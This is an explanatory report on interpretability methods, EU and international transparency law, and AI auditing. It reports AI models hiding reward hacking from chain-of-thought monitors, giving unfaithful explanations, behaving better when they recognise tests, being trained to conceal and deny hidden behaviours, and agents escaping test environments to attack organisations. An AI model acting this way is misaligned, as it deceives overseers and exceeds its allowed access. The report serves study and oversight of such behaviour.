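Giving people more explanatory material may make this worse. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people each made eight predictions with help from a discriminatory model. Those who received the most material followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. They also trusted the model more than those who received the least material did.

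More faithful explanations of a model don't necessarily reveal its biases better. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined hate-speech detectors and found no clear link between how faithfully an explanation tracked a model's behaviour and how well it revealed racial bias. Some explanations that scored higher on the standard measures of faithfulness were consistently worse at revealing the bias.

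Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than a frontier model, with named inputs. Scores are even less informative when the input is a claimant's letter and each word gets a score for its contribution to the output. A caseworker who knows that "moved" scored high still can't tell whether the model treated it as a sign of hardship or of fraud unless somebody examines what happens between the input and the output.

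### Finding concepts inside the network

A large network is hard to explain one unit at a time because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) counts this kind of mismatch among the causes of opacity, since what a model learns may not correspond to any feature people would recognise. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

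A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes the activity at one point in the model, perhaps several thousand numbers, and translates it into a much longer list with millions of slots. It then has to rebuild the original numbers from that list. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the values in all the slots)

where λ sets the price of using the slots. Because every active slot adds to the cost, the autoencoder learns to describe each moment with a few of them and leave the rest at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a slot most strongly and give it a label. The literature calls these slots features, the same word it uses for inputs, so "internal features" is clearer.

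In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million internal features from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in pictures. A plausible label could still be wrong, so the researchers also turned the feature up far beyond its normal range, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is much better evidence than the label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

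The list of features was far from complete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The autoencoder also fails to reconstruct part of the model's activity, and nobody knows whether the missing part matters.

Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) that sparse autoencoders found features with similarly good interpretability scores in trained networks and in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the features' apparent meaning must therefore come from the text fed to the network or from the method. A clear label gives researchers a reason to experiment on the model, but they still need to run the experiment.

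### Tracing a computation from start to finish

Knowing which concepts are active doesn't show how the model uses them. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the path from the prompt to the answer. They first build a stand-in for parts of the network, with internal features in place of the tangled units. They then run a prompt through it and calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others. Removing the weak connections leaves a diagram that a person can read. Finally, they suppress or replace a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

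*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for "capital" to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The experiment showed that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. The answer alone could not have shown this, because the model could have simply memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

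In another case, the model's explanation of its reasoning did not match what it had done. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition some other way.

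Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction doesn't measure the share of a frontier model's behaviour that anyone can explain. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and even a successful diagram captured only part of the computation. Anthropic said at the time that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Software can probably do some of this work, but frontier models now work through far longer documents, often in long chains of actions.

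Some researchers have concluded that full explanation is the wrong goal. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They then gave autoencoders lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at the same company moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems on which researchers can measure whether a method helps.

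### Can a probe tell when a model is lying?

The simpler tool was a linear probe. To make one for honesty, researchers record the model's internal activity as numbers while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups. When the model answers a new question, the probe computes the same sum and flags the answer if the sum exceeds a threshold. The probe doesn't explain how the model produced a dishonest answer, but reliable detection would be enough for many purposes.

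In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research tested linear probes for detecting deception in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. The model played roles such as a trader concealing insider dealing. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still concluded that it did not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

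One reason for caution is that most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day and deceives the user in 100 of them. The probe would catch at least 95 of those but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so a regulator could not reasonably treat each one as proof of deception, though an investigator could check them with a second, slower test.

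The training examples are a harder problem, because researchers usually get dishonest answers by telling the model to lie or by putting it in a story where lying is natural. Nobody knows whether a model that deceived people for reasons of its own would show the same internal pattern. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks reliable examples of such deception to test a detector on, and that it is hard even to say which existing cases count.

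Examining models' internals has already helped researchers study evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability had become more common. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal features linked to recognising a test and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good conduct probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. An outside evaluator who saw only the model's answers could not have run this check directly.

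### The state of the 2027 goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He worried that extremely powerful systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

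The most practical progress in 2026 came from probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes how Google developed probes to detect attempts to use its models for cyberattacks. Existing designs worked poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs and more varied training data helped, and the accurate arrangement that needed the least computation paired a probe with a separate language model that reviewed requests. Google put such probes into public versions of Gemini, so this method of looking inside a frontier model works well enough for a company to rely on every day. But these probes detect a known type of misuse, with plenty of examples to learn from.

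*AuditBench* (2026) tested something closer to Amodei's goal. Its researchers, several of them at Anthropic, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour, using different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only needed to send the model varied prompts and read the replies. Some tools that performed well on their own helped the investigator little.

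The result might be partly due to the investigator's poor use of unfamiliar tools, and better investigators could change it. Implanted behaviours may also be easier to provoke with prompts than problems that arise naturally in training. Still, if interpretability could reliably detect most problems, it would probably have a clear advantage in this sort of contest. On this evidence, reliable detection looks within reach for problems that researchers can specify in advance and illustrate with examples, but much further away for problems nobody has thought of.

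### Reading what the model writes

Reading a model's chain of thought is the easiest of these methods, since it requires only access to the text. But it is hard to know whether the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

There is good reason to think that a model's written reasoning is sometimes part of how it reaches its answer. A standard language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it must produce the next piece. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from several companies and research groups argue that on hard enough tasks the model uses its written reasoning as working memory, so a monitor can read part of what the model is using. On easy tasks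 the model can reach its answer without writing anything, and any reasoning it does write may play little part in the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

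Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than its faithful reasoning. Training the model to get more answers right improved faithfulness at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The same team also trained models in settings with a built-in loophole that let them earn a high score without solving the problem. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a supervisor who relied on that reasoning to detect cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

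These experiments, which used models from early 2025, show that something may influence a model's answer even when its chain of thought doesn't mention it. This matters for the refused applicant because the model may be able to refuse her based on her address without writing the address down. The experiments don't show that models can keep a long and difficult plan out of their written reasoning, since a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down.

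*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about models' explanations of their own decisions. It instead tests whether reading an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes, and finds that on average it does. For instance, if the ministry's model gave her income as the reason for a refusal, a reader would expect a lower income to change the decision and a longer time at the address to make no difference, and could check both predictions.

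Some explanations failed this test by crediting a factor that had no influence, and others by omitting one that did. The researchers also found a case their method couldn't settle, in which GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty about its choice in a moral dilemma. To find out whether such a choice is arbitrary, someone would have to ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer varied.

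The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can carry useful information about most decisions and still omit the factor an overseer most wants to know about, especially if training has encouraged the omission.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Korbak and colleagues called chain of thought a fragile opportunity. Companies reward models for correct final answers, and with enough of this training the reasoning could drift away from language people can follow. If a company also rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what the model actually does. Newer designs might move the reasoning out of the text.

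Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides evidence on the second danger. It describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

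The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the 26% rise applies to the total number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who monitored only the text would have seen talk of cheating fall by more than half and concluded that the penalty was working.

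Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning so that it couldn't affect the model's score. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

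Nobody can therefore judge a chain of thought from the text alone. A model trained to leave things out could write reasoning that looks as frank as that of a model with little to leave out. An overseer also needs to know what the company rewarded and penalised in training, including by accident.

A model might also alter its reasoning without any such training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, better than any other model as of his autumn 2026 post. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't yet exist. This ability weakens the argument that a model couldn't conceal something if it tried, though it doesn't show that a model conceals anything.

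Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. In September 2026 Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth generally sends its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. It can therefore take more steps without writing them down, which makes the comparison with long division on paper less accurate. The text might still be informative, but researchers would have to establish that again for each new design.

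### What the ministry could truthfully tell her

Suppose the welfare ministry replaces its scoring model with a tool that runs on a frontier model, and the same woman asks why it refused her.

The ministry can reliably tell her how changes to her application affect the tool's decisions. It can resubmit her form with five years at the address instead of five months, change nothing else, and run each version many times because the output is partly random. If the tool refuses the five-year version 2% of the time and the five-month version 90% of the time, her recent move made the difference. She can use this finding in an appeal, and the ministry doesn't need to know how the network works to produce it. The finding applies only to this version of the tool and the changes the ministry tried. If the model were small and simple enough, the ministry could also give her the actual rule.

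The applicant can get only a partial account of how the tool got from her address to a refusal. The chain of thought might include the claim that frequent moves suggest fraud, and internal features connected with fraud might be active when the model processes her form. Both are good leads, and the company's researchers could test them by suppressing those features and running the form again. Evidence of bias in the chain of thought deserves more weight than the absence of such evidence, so if the written reasoning treats recent moves as grounds for distrust, the ministry has a problem to investigate.

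Nobody can give her a complete account of the model's computation, or say why training produced a model that treats recent movers this way. Nor can anyone assure her government that the model has no dangerous tendency that testers failed to trigger. Finding a suspicious feature can provide evidence of such a tendency, but researchers have no complete list of what a frontier model contains, so if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

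## What do laws and international agreements already require?

The ministry could truthfully tell the woman how changes to her form would have changed the result. Whether it has to tell her depends on where she lives. If she lives in an EU country and an American company trained the model, two EU laws cover her case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is phasing in, governs AI systems and the companies that make or use them.

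These laws and the international agreements on AI include duties to explain decisions to the people they affect, to document systems for users and regulators, and to give authorities access. Most of these duties require facts about a system or reasons for a decision, and hardly any require an explanation of how a model works internally.

| Duty and instrument | What someone must provide | Legal force in December 2026 | Who can invoke it |
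| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain: GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to a person's data | Binding in the EU | The person, through regulators and courts if necessary |
| Explain: AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Binding, but possibly without effect until December 2027 | The affected person |
| Document: AI Act, Articles 11 and 13 | A technical file and instructions for use | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | EU authorities, and organisations using the system |
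| Document: AI Act, Article 53 | Facts about a general-purpose model's design, training and tests | Binding since August 2025 | EU authorities, and companies building on the model |
| Document: general-purpose AI code of practice | A standard form and reports on serious risks | Voluntary, as a way to meet binding duties | The EU's AI Office |
| Give access: AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents and the model itself, possibly with its weights | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission |
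| Explain and document: Council of Europe convention | Enough information to contest a decision | Not yet in force | Other parties, by negotiation, once in force |
| Explain: OECD and UNESCO principles | Understandable reasons for an output | Not binding | Nobody |
| Document: Hiroshima reporting framework | A company's account of how it manages risk | Voluntary | Nobody, though anyone can read the reports |

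### A right to the reasons behind a decision

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an automated decision about her. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. A 2020 European Parliament study, which Pavlidis cites, faulted the regulation for lacking concrete duties on explainability. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that criticism in February 2025, when it recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

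The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation didn't fit the refusal, because the score indicated very good credit, according to the Vienna court that later handled the dispute.

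In October 2019 another Austrian court found that the company had not told her enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to, saying the company had already met its duty. She went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. Their expert had proposed that it disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different answers counted the same. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

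The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because a person couldn't be expected to follow it. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person affected to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. They also held that complex operations do not excuse a company from explaining them.

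The toy welfare network, which gave the woman a score of −0.6 when she needed at least zero, shows what such an answer might look like. With the rest of her form unchanged, she would have scored just above zero if her address figure had been 0.38 instead of 0.2, or if her income figure had been 0.28 instead of 0.5. Even the highest possible figure for children would have left her below zero. She could use those facts in an appeal. If the ministry sent her the network's eight weights instead, she would have the complete rule, but it would not count as an explanation under the Court's test.

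The word "actually" means that a clear but false explanation doesn't satisfy the law. The Vienna judges had worried that a company could send incorrect information if the customer had no way to check it. The Court of Justice replied that she may see her personal data and check that they are correct, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the score it sent her and the one actually used. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, so people won't have everything they would need to detect a false explanation. In practice, a regulator or judge will often have to check it.

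The ruling treats trade secrets in a similar way. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a company's business secrets. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, stresses that the company can't make this decision itself.

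This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A ministry might try to avoid it by having a caseworker sign every refusal. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that producing a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A caseworker who nearly always follows the model would probably not exempt the decision. A caseworker who really reconsiders each case might, but she could then give her own reasons for the decision.

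### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86, in the European Commission's text of the amended AI Act, covers decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk AI system, even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt from Article 86.

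The wording requires less explanation of the model than the GDPR does. The ministry could say that the tool scored her application, that a caseworker reviewed the score, and that her income and her recent move weighed against her. Nobody would have to explain how the network combined those two factors. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. If courts read the article that way, a vague list of factors would not meet the requirement.

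A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc welcomes Article 86 but expects the GDPR right to limit its practical effect. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so its main value may be in cases where a caseworker plays a real part in the decision and the GDPR gives the person affected no such right.

It isn't clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Under Article 113, any provision without its own date has applied since 2 August 2026. On that reading, she can invoke Article 86 today. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a ministry could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

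### What developers must write down

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the company that makes a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the hardware and software it works with. An inspector could use the version entry to find out whether the company has quietly replaced the model since the ministry tested it. Article 21 requires the company to give authorities the documentation, along with any automatically generated logs under its control, when they make a reasoned request.

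Under Article 13, the ministry must receive instructions for use that state the accuracy it can expect, the known circumstances in which accuracy may fall, and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The ministry could learn from them that the model makes more mistakes about recent immigrants, without learning why.

The same article comes closer than the other documentation rules to requiring an explainable system. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This probably means only that the ministry must know what a score of −0.6 means and how often such scores are wrong, because the instructions need only describe a system's capacity to explain its output "where applicable". A system with no such capacity would seem to have nothing to describe. The requirement could also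 be read more strictly, to mean that the ministry must be able to find out why the woman scored −0.6.

Pavlidis observed in 2024 that the legislators had made explainability a fundamental principle of the Act but left the techniques and exact requirements for later. Technical standards could still make Article 13 stricter. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which the National Law Review says include employment, education and credit assessment. AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The EU published the change nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Until December 2027, the Act doesn't oblige the welfare tool's maker to write the technical file or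 the instructions.

The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models. If the welfare tool runs on one, the model's developer has had its own duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to provide this if asked to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

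The list of what the AI Office can expect, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output it handles, the training methods, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. Engineers can give their reasons for choosing a training method even if nobody can say why the resulting model gave a certain answer. The official list also mentions the relevance of the different parameters, "as applicable", which can hardly mean an account of every weight in a model with hundreds of billions of them.

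Developers who release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open licence are exempt from most of this paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can test an open model without asking permission. But they can't tell from the weights how the company tested the model or what it found, so a ministry that adopts a smaller open model may know less about the model's history than if it had bought a closed one.

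A developer can use the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show that it is meeting its duties. The code's transparency chapter provides a standard documentation form. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, commits companies to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Most of the relevant companies signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The code goes well beyond factual disclosure by asking them to argue that the risks are acceptable and to support this with evaluations, but it doesn't require them to explain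 the model's computation.

### What the Commission can demand to see

To enforce the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, even if the developer can't explain how the model works. Pavlidis, by contrast, wrote that authorities would have no way to ensure compliance without clear explanations of how AI systems reach decisions.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it is obeying the Act. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific advisory panel. It may use outside experts and request access to the model through the interface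 that customers use or by other means, including the source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives "other means" a broad meaning. The Commission may request the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can have any level of access that the company's own employees have. This white-box access would allow the kind of experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features linked to recognising a test. The request must still suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand a model's weights just to check whether a form was complete.

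The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. A developer that learned the test questions from its logs could prepare its model for the next round. When choosing experts, the Commission has to consider their ties to the company, including contracts from at least the previous twelve months. This may be difficult because the field is small and many of the best evaluators have worked with the companies they would be judging.

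The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. It can therefore halt sales based on evidence about risk and conduct, even if the reasons for the model's behaviour are unknown.

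### The first cases

The Commission may soon test how far its powers reach. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

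The Commission sent those requests in October to learn more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The companies can answer these factual questions from logs. It would be harder to determine whether either company should have foreseen what its agents would do, but the Commission could compare each company's risk assessment with what that company knew at the time, as a court does in an ordinary negligence case.

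The more immediate obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

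The Commission's position has some support in the rule that developers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That rule would be odd if their duties began only at release. But if the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission can demand the weights of a model on sale and may have no authority over a more capable one still in testing, which is when these agents got out.

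### A treaty that few have ratified

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and as open to countries outside Europe.

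Article 8 of the convention obliges each party to have adequate requirements for transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks. Article 14, on remedies, is more specific. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, a party must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to authorized bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to an authority. The refused woman already has something close to this under the GDPR, but it could be a real gain for someone in a country with no such law. However, the convention requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations do, and in keeping with its own legal system, so a government has a lot of room to decide how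 much to offer.

The convention has wide exceptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also doesn't cover national defence, or research on systems not yet in use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore exempt a model that its intelligence service uses from the convention's transparency rules. The convention doesn't define national security, so other governments would have no treaty definition to hold that government to.

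The convention does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, at a meeting in Chișinău announced by the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry. The EU isn't a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

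The convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, so two states could both comply with it and still require quite different things of the same developer. The EU declared that it would cover private companies by implementing the AI Act, so ratification will change little for those in the EU. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies directly. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

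A party that thinks another is breaking the convention can negotiate with it or raise the matter at a conference of the parties. Parties will have to report on what they have done to apply the convention. The convention creates no inspectors and gives no government the right to examine a model in another country.

### Principles and voluntary reports

Non-binding agreements call for more explanation than binding ones, perhaps because no one is legally required to provide it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output so that people can understand and challenge it, but only where providing that information is feasible and useful. That limit makes the principles easier to accept for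 companies whose models nobody can fully explain.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, went further in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 of its member states adopted. The recommendation's definition of explainability covers the inputs, the outputs and the functioning of each algorithmic building block, including how each block contributes to the result. Read literally, this is more than any developer of a frontier model could explain today. The states that adopted the recommendation include China but not the United States, which was outside UNESCO at the time. The United States rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

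Pavlidis classes the OECD principles as soft law, commitments that carry no legal penalty, and argues that the risks of AI justify moving to binding rules. He would keep the soft rules as a supplement because they are easier to adapt. That seems sensible, but legislators who turned UNESCO's wording into binding law would either ban frontier models or, more likely, ignore their own rule. The EU avoided this problem by requiring reasons that a person can use.

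The OECD also runs the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, the Hiroshima reporting framework. It opened in February 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies were among the organisations that filed reports that year. Besides risk assessment, testing and incidents, the reports cover who is responsible for what inside the company and how it helps people tell where AI-generated content came from. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* compares the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks and expresses hope that governments will be able to compare and build on them. The comparison is a little generous, since banks can face penalties for misstating their risks, while these companies report voluntarily. The article proposes adding AI agents and model security to the framework, two subjects that the summer's break-ins have made more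 pressing.

### Which governments can use these rules?

The European Commission is a foreign authority to the American company that trained the welfare model. It is also a multilateral institution, since it acts for 27 states under rules they have agreed to. So at least one multilateral institution has the legal right to examine frontier models that it neither built nor owns, including their weights. The Commission hasn't publicly used that right to its full extent, and it has advantages that a new UN body would lack. Companies want to sell to several hundred million Europeans, and the Commission can fine them and defend its decisions in courts whose rulings bind the member states.

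Now suppose Kenya's government buys the same welfare tool. Kenyan officials can read the developer's public summary of its training content and its Hiroshima report, if it filed one. They have no right to the documents that the AI Office can request, and they can't ask for an evaluation under Article 92. The Act protects business secrets and other confidential information, so the Commission can't freely pass on what it learns. Article 78 allows but doesn't require the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, and only where sharing is necessary and the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

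Kenya could pass a law like the EU's, though a developer might leave a smaller market rather than disclose its files. Kenya could also use the purchase contract to require a fixed version of the system, error rates from a trial on Kenyan applications, and the right to rerun a refused case. A supplier would probably agree to those terms more readily than to handing over its weights. The terms would give a Kenyan applicant much of what an Austrian applicant can get from a court.

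## What must an outside auditor be able to see?

The European Commission can ask for a model's weights, while a ministry in Kenya might have to negotiate for the right to rerun a refused application. How much either could learn depends on what its experts can see and what they want to find out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access shows an auditor none of the model's internal workings, grey-box access shows some of them, and white-box access shows all of them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the documents, data and decisions behind the model, and asking staff is often the quickest way to understand these. When the paper was written, outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access.

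Many governments have less than that. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that even their experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Such data can mislead even when every number is accurate. Suppose a company tests a model under five sets of standing instructions, and the model fails 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 2% and 6% of the time. The company could send a foreign regulator only the three lowest figures. The regulator would not know that the other two existed, or that the version on sale in its country used the instructions with the 6% failure rate.

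### Testing by outputs alone

With black-box access, the auditor chooses what to test, so the company no longer controls which results the auditor sees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and works however the system is built. For the welfare tool, an auditor could submit 20,000 invented applications, change one detail at a time and count the wrong refusals in each group. This would provide most of what a discrimination inquiry needs.

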